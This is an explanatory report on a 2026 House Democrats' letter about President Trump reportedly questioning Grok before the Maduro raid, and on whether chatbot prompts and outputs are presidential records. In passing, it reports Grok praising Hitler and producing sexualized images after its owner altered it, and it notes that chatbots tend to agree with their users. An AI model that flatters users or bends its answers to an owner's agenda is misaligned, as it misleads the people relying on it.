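# The House Democrats' letter asking whether President Trump uses the Grok chatbot for official decisions

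## What did the letter say, and who sent it?

On October 28, 2026, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump to ask whether he takes advice from Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, in carrying out his official duties. They demanded that the White House preserve its official conversations with chatbots, including both users' prompts and the chatbots' answers, and send someone to brief them behind closed doors by 5 p.m. on November 11.

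The House Democrats wrote four weeks after TIME reported that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. According to TIME, Trump asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces seized Maduro on January 3, 2026. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

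### The senders and their committees

Raskin is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Committee on the Judiciary, and Garcia is the ranking member of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans had the majority in the House in October 2026, so they chaired both committees and controlled the committees' subpoenas, which legally compel a person to testify or produce documents. A ranking member cannot issue a subpoena alone. CBS News described earlier letters from Democrats as requests that the White House has no legal obligation to answer.

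The Judiciary Committee handles legislation on the federal courts, civil liberties, immigration and constitutional amendments, and it oversees the Justice Department. The Oversight Committee can investigate almost any part of the federal government, and House rules also give it responsibility for the National Archives and public records, which makes it directly relevant to a dispute over chatbot records. The Justice Department is relevant because its Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act, the 1978 law on which Raskin and Garcia rely, unconstitutional in April 2026. The House Democrats' Litigation Task Force says in *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate-Era Law* that both men had already helped lead a court brief defending the Act.

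Congressional Democrats had been writing letters about Grok for more than a year. In July 2025 Raskin signed one from Friedman, Gottheimer and colleagues (2025), who asked the Defense Department to confirm that Grok's extremist outputs would never reappear in military applications. Democrats on the Oversight Committee asked the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, how it was using Grok, after the government technology news site FedScoop revealed that the agency was testing it. In February 2026 a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), asked whether X, Musk's social network, or any third party would have access to the department's prompts, outputs and logs. Garcia had also been pursuing records more generally, and on August 27, 2026 he reminded 40 agencies and the National Archives of their duty to preserve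 communications, including Signal messages, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026).

Those letters all concerned agencies, which the Federal Records Act covers. The October letter concerned the president's own conduct, so it falls under the Presidential Records Act, which covers the president and the people who advise him directly. A year earlier, Raskin and Garcia (2025) had written to Trump to accuse him of trying to have the Justice Department pay him $230 million. They addressed that letter to "The White House (whatever's left of it)," but in 2026 they used the ordinary address and began with a question.

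### Grok and its owner

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released Grok that November. People use Grok through its own app and on X. SpaceX, a large federal contractor with Musk as chief executive, took over xAI in February 2026. Grok's owner now sells rocket launches and satellite services to the government whose president was reportedly asking Grok questions.

Agencies across the federal government were already using Grok when Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter. The Pentagon signed a multimillion-dollar deal for it in July 2025, according to Kimmins's Daily Beast article *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (2026). The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management use it to varying degrees, and the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level federal security authorization, according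 to Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). It is therefore not unusual for an official to use Grok at work, but the December meeting was different because the user was the president and the chatbot's owner was in the room.

Musk had also advised Trump and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut government spending. At the time, nearly 50 House Democrats called on the administration to stop using unauthorized AI systems in that effort, according to Reuters' *Nearly 50 House Democrats say no to unauthorized AI in Trump administration* (2025). Musk announced in May 2025 that he was leaving to concentrate on his businesses. He had been gone for about half a year by the December meeting, and Raskin and Garcia call him Trump's "former advisor."

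### When the letter became public

Press accounts give three different days for the letter. The first page is dated Wednesday, October 28. Politico obtained a copy first and published its story by early Thursday, October 29, since Political Wire's *Democrats Want Trump's Conversations with Grok* (2026) quoted from it at 5:11 that morning, Eastern time. House Oversight Committee Democrats announced the letter later that day in a press release, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump's ...* (2026). Wilkinson wrote that Garcia and Raskin sent it on Thursday, which is possible if it went out a day after they dated it. Cortellessa's TIME article of Friday, October 30, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026), says the letter was unveiled that day, which cannot be right because the press release came out the day before.

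The letter was dated six days before the November 3 midterm elections. Politico treated it as a preview of what a Democratic House would do, and Cortellessa pointed out that Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair their committees if their party won. A chair has much more power than a ranking member to get an answer, so the timing gave the White House a reason to take the request more seriously than most letters from the minority.

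### The claim that the conversations belong to the United States

In the text that House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) posted, Raskin and Garcia open by asking whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. If so, they write, the prompts and outputs are "the sole property of the United States" and must by law be kept. Their claim covers prompts that the president, his staff or his advisers in the Executive Office of the President have submitted to chatbots in the course of official duties. The Executive Office consists of the offices that directly advise and assist the president, including the White House Office and the National Security Council.

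The letter names five chatbots: Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity, a search chatbot. The list is introduced with "including, but not limited to", so the claim also covers conversations with other chatbots.

Raskin and Garcia limit their claim to prompts submitted in carrying out "constitutional, statutory, or other official or ceremonial duties," a phrase from the Act's definition of a presidential record, which they quote in their first footnote. If Trump asked Grok about a golf swing, the claim would not cover that question. Some summaries missed this limit. A post on X that appears in Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), for example, describes the two as wanting every White House prompt and answer preserved, which is broader than what they wrote.

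The claim covers staff and advisers as well as the president, so it does not depend on the answer to the opening question, despite the "If so." If an aide had asked Claude to help draft a speech for Trump, Raskin and Garcia would say that the aide's prompt and the draft belonged to the public, even if Trump had never used Grok.

They then explain why they are asking by recounting the December meeting, Grok's reported answer that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate Maduro's fall, the attack a few weeks later, and Trump's reported conclusion that Grok was "ingenious" after Venezuelan exiles in the United States did celebrate. Their footnotes cite only two articles for the conversation with Grok, the TIME article and one published the same day by the technology site TechCrunch. They offer no witness or document of their own, so their letter adds no evidence that the conversation took place.

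### Three reasons for concern

Raskin and Garcia give three reasons for finding the episode "deeply troubling." The first concerns the decision to attack Venezuela. They say Trump bypassed Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, and brought a "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" technology into foreign policy. To show that the technology makes errors, they cite two reports about the US military. In one, someone writing an intelligence report relied on a chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and the military prepared to intercept the ship before officials found the mistake. In the other, overreliance on AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. AFP noted that neither episode shows that Grok was involved. Raskin and Garcia also demand records about any of the administration's "blunders," including the war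 on Iran, that were caused by relying too heavily on AI.

This reason combines two independent complaints. Whether Trump ordered the attack without authorization from Congress does not depend on whether he had talked to a chatbot first, and a chatbot's unreliability would be a problem even in a decision that Congress had approved.

The letter's wording shifts from question to assertion. On the first page, Raskin and Garcia ask "whether" Trump uses Grok for official decisions, and they attribute the December meeting to "public reports." On the second page, they tell him that "you consulted Grok—but not Congress—on your military deployment to Venezuela" and that "now we discover that you sought advice on this same operation" from a chatbot. They return to "if" in the closing passage. They cite nothing new between the question and the assertion, which is also broader than the report behind it.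 In that report, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. That question may well have been part of planning an operation, but it is different from asking a chatbot whether to send troops or how to use them.

The House Democrats do not allege that Grok caused the raid. They say the conversation and the attack were a few weeks apart and leave readers to infer a connection. Kimmins went further, writing that the concerns came from reports suggesting that the Grok sessions inspired the operation.

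The second reason is security. Raskin and Garcia argue that "unsecured use" of chatbots by Trump and his closest advisers exposes the country to acute risks, and they support this with examples of secrets handled badly:

- Hegseth used unsecured channels to pass on information about coming US strikes to his wife, his brother and his personal lawyer.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of such markets, continues to let Americans bet on events that include US invasions.
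- A US soldier used classified information to place large bets on Maduro's removal on Polymarket, a prediction market. The Justice Department announced charges in April 2026.

None of these involved a chatbot. They are fair evidence of carelessness with secrets around the same operation, but Raskin and Garcia infer from them that Trump's use of Grok was careless too. Most of their argument depends on whether he used the consumer version or a government version, and they cite no evidence on that. Anyone can get the consumer version, while a government version comes under contract with separate security and data terms.

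They add that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. A footnote cites Newsweek's report that Tesla earned $4.7 billion in revenue from China between April and June, about 17 percent of the company's total for the quarter. They worry that a man with this much at stake in China owns the chatbot the president was reportedly asking about Venezuela, though they do not accuse Musk of telling anyone there about the conversation.

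The Democrats' third reason is that chatbots can be "manipulated to suit the commercial, political, or personal agendas of their ..." Their examples are Grok's production of sexualized images, some of children, and its praise of Adolf Hitler in July 2025 after Musk had it changed to be less "politically correct." These are good evidence that an owner can alter what a chatbot tells its users, sometimes with results he may not have intended, but they don't show that anyone shaped the answer about Venezuela. Still, of the three reasons, this one is most closely linked to the demand for preservation, because without the prompts and outputs nobody could later check whether the answers favored the owner's interests.

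Raskin and Garcia end this part much more harshly, calling Grok "Hitler-friendly" and writing that Americans have a right to know if "an unelected oligarch" is influencing policy through an "AI-generated alter ego."

### What the briefing was to cover

The request was for a closed-door briefing by a White House representative, so Trump himself would not have to appear. The X post in Tech Times UK put the number of briefing demands at ten. News reports and the committee's press release paraphrase them and divide them up differently. Together they give these subjects:

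| Subject | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Trump's use of AI chatbots | AFP; House Oversight Committee Democrats |
| Whether Trump consulted Grok in front of people outside the government, including Musk | Tech Times UK |
| Policies for retaining prompts and outputs | Wilkinson; Tech Times UK; House Oversight Committee Democrats |
| Contracts with chatbot vendors | Wilkinson; Tech Times UK |
| Whether vendors can train their models on what government users type | Tech Times UK |
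| Systems for detecting staff who break the rules | Wilkinson |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Wilkinson; AFP; Tech Times UK |
| Restrictions on entering classified information | AFP; Tech Times UK |
| Access to the conversations by vendors, subcontractors or other outside parties | Wilkinson; AFP; Tech Times UK |
| Past incidents with chatbots that raised concerns | Wilkinson |

Most of these subjects are rules, contracts and safeguards. A White House official could answer questions about nearly all of them without disclosing any prompts, and none of these accounts mentions a request for the conversations with the chatbot. Only the first two subjects would require the White House to say whether the December meeting went as TIME described it.

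According to Wilkinson, Raskin and Garcia set a deadline of November 11 to leave their committees time for legislative and remedial action. That was two weeks after the date on the letter and fell on Veterans Day, a federal holiday. The first response came earlier, when an unnamed White House official told Politico that the White House preserves all the records the law requires. The official did not say whether those records include conversations with a chatbot.

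## What is Trump reported to have asked Grok?

Almost everything the public knows about the conversation comes from a few sentences in Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a long profile of Trump that TIME published on October 1. Eric Cortellessa, a senior correspondent at the magazine, interviewed Trump in the Oval Office for 75 minutes. Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) quoted the sentences on Grok at length the evening the profile was published.

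They describe a "clandestine" meeting in December 2025, when Musk returned to the Oval Office and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. The US military was then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump alleged were carrying drugs. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. An official who was there recalled Grok answering that Maduro was a repressive and very unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate if he fell. The United States captured Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious."

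TIME reported that Trump spent hours asking Grok about himself, but it reported only one question about Venezuela. Some retellings merged the two. For example, Tomazin's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (2026) begins with Trump spending hours asking whether Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's capture, which would be a much more serious consultation than the one TIME described. The passage also leaves out the day of the meeting, who typed the prompts, and whether Trump followed up on the answer.

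### How strong is the evidence?

TIME did not name any of its sources for the conversation, and it attributed different parts of the story to different people.

| Claim | Source TIME gives | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Musk met Trump privately in the Oval Office in December 2025 | None in that sentence | Fair; visitor logs or staff could confirm it |
| Trump questioned Grok for hours about his presidency and legacy | One official who was present | Fair; a direct witness, but only one |
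| Trump asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture | None in that sentence, though the answer comes from the official present | Fair, for the same reason |
| Grok's output described Maduro as unpopular and predicted celebrations | The official present | Fair for the gist, weak for the wording |
| Trump thought Grok was ingenious | "Officials" | Weak; a judgment about Trump's opinion, possibly secondhand |

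In TIME's follow-up of October 30, Cortellessa attributed the account of the hours of questions to "an official who was present" and called the meeting previously undisclosed. TIME therefore stood by its story after the House Democrats had taken it up, but it did not cite a second witness.

Nobody has published a transcript. InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME report, noted this the day after the story appeared. The official was describing a long conversation up to ten months after it took place, and may remember the gist of an answer but not its wording or caveats.

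Raskin and Garcia's letter puts Grok's reported answer in quotation marks, but the words are TIME's summary of what the official remembered. In the text that House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted, Grok "advised" Trump that the Venezuelan leader was a "deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate" his fall. A reader could easily take this for the chatbot's output, though the "and that" is a sign of reported speech. Raskin and Garcia took the wording from TechCrunch's story about the TIME article.

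Other details changed as the story spread. TIME attributed the report of Trump's admiration for Grok to "officials," but *Стало відомо, що Grok підбурював Трампа до захоплення президента Венесуели* (Сизов, 2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of the TechCrunch story, attributes it to the same source as the account of the conversation. However many articles repeat the account, it is no more certain, because they all go back to the same passage in TIME.

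Neither Trump, Musk nor xAI had publicly confirmed or denied the conversation in coverage through the end of October. TIME printed no response about it from the White House, Musk or xAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026), although the profile quoted Trump on other questions about AI. The Daily Beast contacted Musk and the White House after the letter came out, and Kimmins reported no answer from either. The White House did not immediately respond to AFP. The official who spoke to Politico talked about preserving records but did not mention the meeting.

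The White House's silence is weak evidence either way, because it often ignores questions about anonymous reports, whether or not they are true. The official's motive is also hard to guess, because the story makes Musk's product look good but Trump look credulous. Musk had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, since the Pentagon had announced a few days before the TIME article that he and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, would lead a study of battlefield technology.

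The meeting probably took place, and Trump probably asked something close to the reported question. This evidence isn't good enough to support an argument that depends on the exact wording of the answer.

### From the boat strikes to the capture

The question about Maduro came in the middle of a military campaign that had been growing for three months.

- September 2025: US forces began attacking boats off the Venezuelan coast. The attacks killed more than 100 people, according to PolitiFact. Fortune (2026) reported at least 36 known strikes by late January, only one of which came after Maduro's capture.
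- Early December 2025: The force for the raid was in place, after months of intelligence work on Maduro's movements. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this account at a news conference on January 3.
- December 2025: The United States began seizing oil tankers off Venezuela, as Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* (2026) notes.
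- December 2025, on a day that TIME did not give: Trump met Musk and asked Grok about Maduro's capture.
- Early January 2026: Trump authorized the operation after months of increasing pressure on Maduro's government, TIME (2026) reported in its edition of January 16. Caine said the final order came at 10:46 p.m. Eastern time on January 2.
- January 3, 2026: US forces attacked Caracas and seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. Trump told reporters that they had acted "at my direction," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026).

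### Could Grok have influenced the decision?

Trump already had the idea of capturing Maduro when he consulted Grok, since his reported prompt asked what would happen if the United States did so. If Caine's dates are right, the military had also spent months preparing the raid and had its force ready by about the time of the meeting.

The conversation could still have had a smaller influence, because Trump gave his final approval afterward, perhaps only two or three weeks later. He may still have had doubts about the plan, quite possibly including whether Venezuelans would treat American troops as liberators or invaders. An encouraging answer might have made that doubt easier to dismiss.

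No published evidence shows that Grok influenced Trump's decision about the raid, as Tech Times UK also noted. Such evidence might come from an aide who heard Trump cite Grok while the raid was under discussion, or from a witness who saw him hesitate before the meeting but not after it. The official cited by TIME described a question and an answer, but TIME did not report what Trump did with the answer before January.

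It is unclear when Trump made the remark about Grok being "ingenious." TIME placed it after the sentence about celebrations, and Raskin and Garcia took it to mean that Trump was impressed because the prediction seemed to have come true. Truthout presented it as his reaction to the answer itself. If Trump was already impressed in December, the answer is more likely to have influenced his decision. If he was impressed only in January, that was too late to affect the decision, though it might make him more willing to ask Grok about the next one.

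Trump's stated reasons for the raid also suggest that the chatbot did not play a large role. TIME reported in January that he presented the raid as a blow against drug trafficking and a way to gain control of Venezuela's oil. Neither aim depended on whether Venezuelans would be pleased. Grok may have reassured Trump, but it probably didn't change his mind about an operation he had been moving toward for months.

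### A forecast of the reaction

Many accounts of the story presented a prediction as advice. TechCrunch's headline said Grok reportedly encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. Truthout's headline said Trump used Grok to help talk himself into an invasion, and the headline on Tomazin's article described him as "talked into a war." House Oversight Committee Democrats wrote in their press release that he had sought advice "concerning U.S. military actions in Venezuela."

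According to TIME, Trump asked Grok for a forecast and got one. Someone can predict that people will celebrate a ruler's fall and still think an attack would be illegal, too dangerous or not worth it. Making a recommendation requires weighing those concerns, and the official did not report that Grok's output included such an assessment or that Trump asked for one.

Hearing only about a favorable consequence can push someone a little toward acting, even if nobody recommends it. The reported answer doesn't mention casualties, resistance by the armed forces or a plan for who would govern afterward, though the official may have left those parts out. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so Trump's phrasing may have affected the answer.

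The forecast was not hard to make, because anyone who followed the news knew that Maduro was unpopular. He had declared victory in a July 2024 election that international observers called fraudulent, and the opposition candidate, Edmundo González Urrutia, had won about 70 percent of the vote, according to PolitiFact. María Corina Machado, the opposition leader who won the Nobel Peace Prize, had an approval rating of 72 percent among Venezuelans the previous March. The chatbot's answer probably added very little to what Trump's own diplomats and intelligence agencies could tell him.

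These figures measure what Venezuelans thought of Maduro and his rivals, not whether they supported a foreign army seizing him. A voter might want Maduro gone and still object to American missiles in Caracas. The reported answer seems to omit this distinction, because the prompt was about a capture by the United States and the answer was about Maduro's "downfall."

Some people did celebrate. TIME reported celebrations "in the streets" but didn't say where. Raskin and Garcia attributed them to exiles in the United States, and the article by Сизов links to a New York Times story about exiles. People who had left Venezuela under Maduro were more likely to welcome his capture than those who stayed, so their reaction is a poor guide to opinion in the country. A photograph in The Intercept's *The U.S. Desperately Wants Back in the Business of Empire With Venezuela* (2026) shows government supporters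 rallying in Caracas the day after the raid. That crowd is not a fair sample either, because Maduro's officials still ran the country and his opponents had good reason to celebrate in private.

The prediction was also very easy to fulfill. "Many" could mean a few hundred thousand people or most of the population, and "likely" allowed for it not happening at all. If Trump came to trust Grok because this answer turned out well, he concluded too much from a weak test.

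The answer also did not cover what would follow the celebrations. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Carolina Jiménez Sandoval, a Venezuelan who heads the human rights organization Washington Office on Latin America, told a columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "the government remains the same." By October, Maduro was fighting drug-trafficking charges in a US federal court and Venezuelans had still not had a free election. Tomazin wrote that events had proved messier than the chatbot's prediction suggested. This criticism is unfair because the prediction, as TIME reported it, concerned only how people would react, but it does show how little of the decision the question covered.

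### "Grok—but not Congress"

Raskin and Garcia's sharpest criticism is that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress before sending troops to Venezuela. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but it also makes the president commander in chief, a role that presidents of both parties have read broadly. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have ordered many attacks since then without its approval.

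Congress tried to limit the practice with the War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 over Richard Nixon's veto. The law requires a president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, to report to it within 48 hours of sending them, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorizes them to stay. The raid was over in hours, so the time limit could not have stopped it. Only the duty to consult applied beforehand, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring it. Courts have usually declined to hear lawmakers' complaints that a president violated the resolution.

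Raskin and Garcia's word "consulted" matches the verb in that law, although the passage itself relies on the constitutional power to declare war.

The administration defended the raid with an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which later declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The office's lawyers argued that Trump did not need permission from Congress because the operation "did not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense," as quoted by AlterNet. For decades, under presidents of both parties, the office has considered whether the use of force serves an important national interest and whether its expected nature, scope and duration are limited enough to fall short of war.

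A White House official also described the raid to CNN as an arrest. The official said it was meant to bring in a longtime fugitive who headed a drug-trafficking terrorist organization, and that his "rendition" to the United States was lawful. This argument has a precedent. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush sent troops into Panama without authorization from Congress, and they captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who was under indictment in Florida on drug charges.

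Trump's statements make the defense harder. He told reporters on January 3 that the country had used "overwhelming American military power, air, land, and sea" in an assault unlike anything since the Second World War. When the New York Times asked him four days later whether the United States would remain in control of Venezuela for more than a year, he replied, "I would say much longer." A short raid to arrest one man fits the Justice Department's test fairly well, but an attack on a capital followed by years of American control does not. The administration could answer that putting pressure on a government is different from continued fighting.

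Raskin and Garcia write in the same sentence that Trump acted without a vote in Congress and that he consulted Grok, as though the two were equally certain. No one disputes that he acted without a vote, since his lawyers argued only that he did not need one. The claim that he consulted Grok comes from a single unnamed official.

The comparison works better as a complaint about secrecy. At the January 3 news conference, Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had not told Congress in advance because the plan might leak. If TIME's official is right, Trump had by then raised the capture of Maduro in front of Musk, who had left the government months earlier, and in a prompt to Grok, which Musk's company makes. Although a question about how Venezuelans would react did not reveal a date or a plan, it revealed what the president was considering at a time when his administration thought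 members of Congress could not be trusted with that information.

### Other chatbot use by Trump and his aides

Raskin and Garcia's stated reasons for concern include no other occasion on which Trump or a named White House aide asked a chatbot for advice. The rest of the evidence about Trump's habits concerns pictures and videos. He has posted many AI-generated images on Truth Social, his social network, including one of himself as Jesus, and in February 2026 his account carried a racist video depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as apes, according to Tomazin. These posts show that he likes what AI can produce, but they don't establish that he consults it about policy, and someone else may have made them.

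There is more evidence of chatbot use elsewhere in the government. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* described the administration as "increasingly reliant" on Grok while Musk's DOGE was active. The Pentagon's head of AI said in June 2026 that the military had used a government version of Grok in the war with Iran. Neither account describes chatbot use by the president's closest advisers.

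## Are a president's chatbot conversations official records?

Raskin and Garcia claim that the public owns the White House's chatbot conversations. That depends on whether a prompt and its output meet the Presidential Records Act's definition of a presidential record, regardless of whether Grok influenced the raid on Venezuela. Conversations about official business very probably do, because Congress defined the term by who created or received the material and what it relates to, not by the technology. The claim is weaker if Trump spoke to Grok on someone else's phone or was only asking about himself. Whether the Act is constitutional is a separate question.

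### Nixon's tapes and the 1978 law

Until the twentieth century, presidents usually took their papers home. Seven former senior National Archives officials recount this history in a court filing, Peterson, Carlin and colleagues' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and write that treating the papers as private property led to the loss and destruction of important records. Franklin Roosevelt gave his papers to the government in 1939 and later presidents did the same, but the gifts were voluntary and no law let anyone check whether they were complete.

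That arrangement ended after Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974. According to *The Presidential Records Act* (2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, he soon signed an agreement with the head of the General Services Administration about his White House tapes. It allowed the tapes to be destroyed after ten years or on his death, whichever came first. Congress responded that year with a law that put Nixon's materials under government control. In 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act, which applies to presidential terms beginning on or after January 20, 1981.

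Section 2202 of the Act, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, gives the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. Under section 2203, the president alone is responsible for their custody and access while he is in office. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, takes over when he leaves, and the public can begin requesting records five years later. The Act therefore requires Trump to keep official prompts but not to make them public during his term.

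### What the Act covers and requires

Section 2201 begins with "documentary material," a long list that runs from books and correspondence to "electronic or mechanical recordations, whether in analog, digital, or any other form." Congress added the words about digital and other forms in 2014. Documentary material is a presidential record if it meets two conditions:

- The president, his immediate staff, or a person or unit in the Executive Office of the President that advises or assists him created or received it.
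- They did so in the course of activities that relate to or affect the president's official duties.

The Presidential Records Act's definition of presidential records excludes agency records, stocks of stationery, extra copies kept for convenience, and personal records. A personal record must be of a "purely private or nonpublic character" and neither relate to nor affect the president's duties. The Act's examples are diaries not used for government business, papers of private political associations, and material about the president's own election.

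Section 2203 requires the president to make sure that his official activities, deliberations, decisions and policies are "adequately documented," which can mean writing something down when no record exists. As far as practicable, he and his staff must label material as presidential or personal when they create or receive it, and file the two separately.

The president may destroy records that no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, but he must first ask the Archivist for a written opinion. If the Archivist wants to consult Congress, the president must send the disposal schedule to the relevant committees and wait at least 60 days while Congress is in session. Neither the Archivist nor the committees can veto the disposal under these provisions. The text of section 2203 doesn't require the president to notify Congress if the Archivist has no concerns,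 although the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits over the Act, describes notice as required either way.

Raskin and Garcia write in their letter that the conversations "legally must be preserved for posterity." That slightly overstates the law, since the Presidential Records Act allows disposal of records that no longer have value. But it would be hard to argue that a president's question about capturing a foreign leader, asked weeks before he ordered the capture, has no historical value. Another small defect is that their footnote quotes only the ownership clause and the definition, and leaves out section 2203, which contains the duty to preserve.

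### Applying the definition to a prompt and its output

Suppose Trump types the reported question about Maduro into a chatbot and reads the answer. The question and answer are both digital text, so they are documentary material, and Trump created the first and received the second. Both relate to his duties as commander in chief because they concern a military operation that only he could order, and none of the exclusions applies to them.

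A chatbot's answer would count as a presidential record even if Trump ignored it, because the definition covers material from activities that "relate to" his duties. The definition also sets no minimum level of importance, so a prompt to shorten a proclamation about National Dairy Month would be a presidential record too.

The least certain step is whether someone "receives" text that a machine generates for him. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, written for North Carolina officials, supports Raskin and Garcia's reading. It treats an official's work prompts as records "made" under state law and the outputs as records "received." That law does not bind the White House, but the federal Act uses nearly the same two verbs.

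Raskin and Garcia apply their claim to prompts from advisers throughout the Executive Office of the President, which is too broad because some parts of that office create federal records rather than presidential ones. The Congressional Research Service lists the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy among them. If an adviser in the science office asked Claude about chip exports, the Federal Records Act would determine whether anyone had to keep the conversation. The White House Office and the National Security Council, where Trump's closest aides work, do create presidential records.

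It is also unclear what "sole property" means for a copy on a chatbot company's computers. The Act requires the president and the Archivist to preserve records, but not the company. Raskin and Garcia could reasonably say that the White House must obtain a copy, but it is harder to argue from this Act alone that xAI would break the law by deleting its own.

### The rule on private messaging accounts

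In 2014 Congress added section 2209 to deal with officials who use private email and messaging accounts for government work. The president, the vice president and their close staff may not create or send a presidential record using a non-official messaging account unless they copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. An employee can face discipline if a supervisor finds that they intentionally broke the rule, but the section has no equivalent penalty for the president.

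This rule may not apply to chatbots. The U.S. Code defines electronic messages in section 2209 as email and other messaging systems "used for purposes of communicating between individuals." A person who asks Grok a question is not communicating with an individual in the ordinary sense of the word. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court read the word the same way in patent law, ruling that an AI system could not be an inventor because an inventor must be an "individual," meaning a human being.

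Messages between Trump and another leader are a much clearer case. They pass between two people, so the copying rule would cover any official message Trump sent from a private account. In January 2026, he posted screenshots of texts from President Emmanuel Macron of France. American Oversight's *Demanding Answers on Trump's Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App* (2026) describes the watchdog group's request that the White House confirm it was keeping such messages.

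There is a reasonable argument that Section 2209 covers at least some chatbot conversations. It defines a messaging account as "any account that sends electronic messages" and forbids staff to "create" a record using a private one. An X account can send direct messages to other people and also gives access to Grok. Someone who uses Grok through a personal X account may therefore be creating a record with a messaging account, even though the chatbot is not an individual. On this reading, the rule would cover a question to Grok on X but not the same question in an app that only offers a chatbot. Congress, which wrote the rule in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released, probably did not intend that difference.

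The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes a Senate report from that year, which says lawmakers wanted to preserve all presidential records, including those "sent from a personal electronic messaging account." That purpose favors a broad reading, although the report, too, was about messages that people send. Another gap in the rule is that there appears to be no legal definition of an "official" or "non-official" account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Messaging Recordkeeping Requirements* (2019). An aide who pays for a ChatGPT subscription but uses it only for work could dispute which kind of account it is.

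Even if section 2209 does not apply to chatbots, official conversations with them are still presidential records under section 2201, and the president must preserve them. But the 20-day deadline and the specific basis for disciplining staff would not apply. That could matter a good deal in practice, because people are more likely to lose a record when they have no deadline for saving it.

### The National Archives' narrower advice to agencies

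William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent federal agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) on August 21, 2026. It takes a much narrower view of what counts as a record than Raskin and Garcia do. The Archives advises that using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts are likely to be records if an employee saves them in an agency system and circulates them or uses them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its system and uses them for official business.

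The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks an AI system early questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject. She never saves the answers in an agency system, shares them or uses them. The answers are likely not records, even if she has kept the chatbot's log in case she needs it. The Archives also advises that material held only by an outside service such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" something an agency has received.

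If the same approach applied to Trump, the White House would have a fairly good defense. No one has reported that Trump or his staff saved the December conversation, and it is not known whether he relied on the answer. But the Archives also tells agencies to consider whether they shared the information or used it in official business. At least two other people were reportedly in the room, and the question concerned a possible military operation.

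The guidance does not apply to Trump or his immediate staff, because it interprets only the Federal Records Act. The two laws differ in ways that matter here:

| | Federal Records Act | Presidential Records Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | An agency made or received the material, and has preserved it or should preserve it, as evidence of government activity or for its information | The president or covered staff created or received the material in activities related to his duties |
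| Work notes kept only for convenience | The Archives treats them as non-records | Not exempt unless they are purely private or fit another exclusion |
| Short-lived material | Agencies can destroy some records as soon as they no longer need them | All records start as permanent; the president must follow the disposal procedure |

Because the word "received" appears in both laws, a White House lawyer could still use the Archives' definition of it to argue that an output Trump read on a screen and never saved isn't a record. The argument would be much weaker for the prompt, because Trump created it, regardless of where the company stored it.

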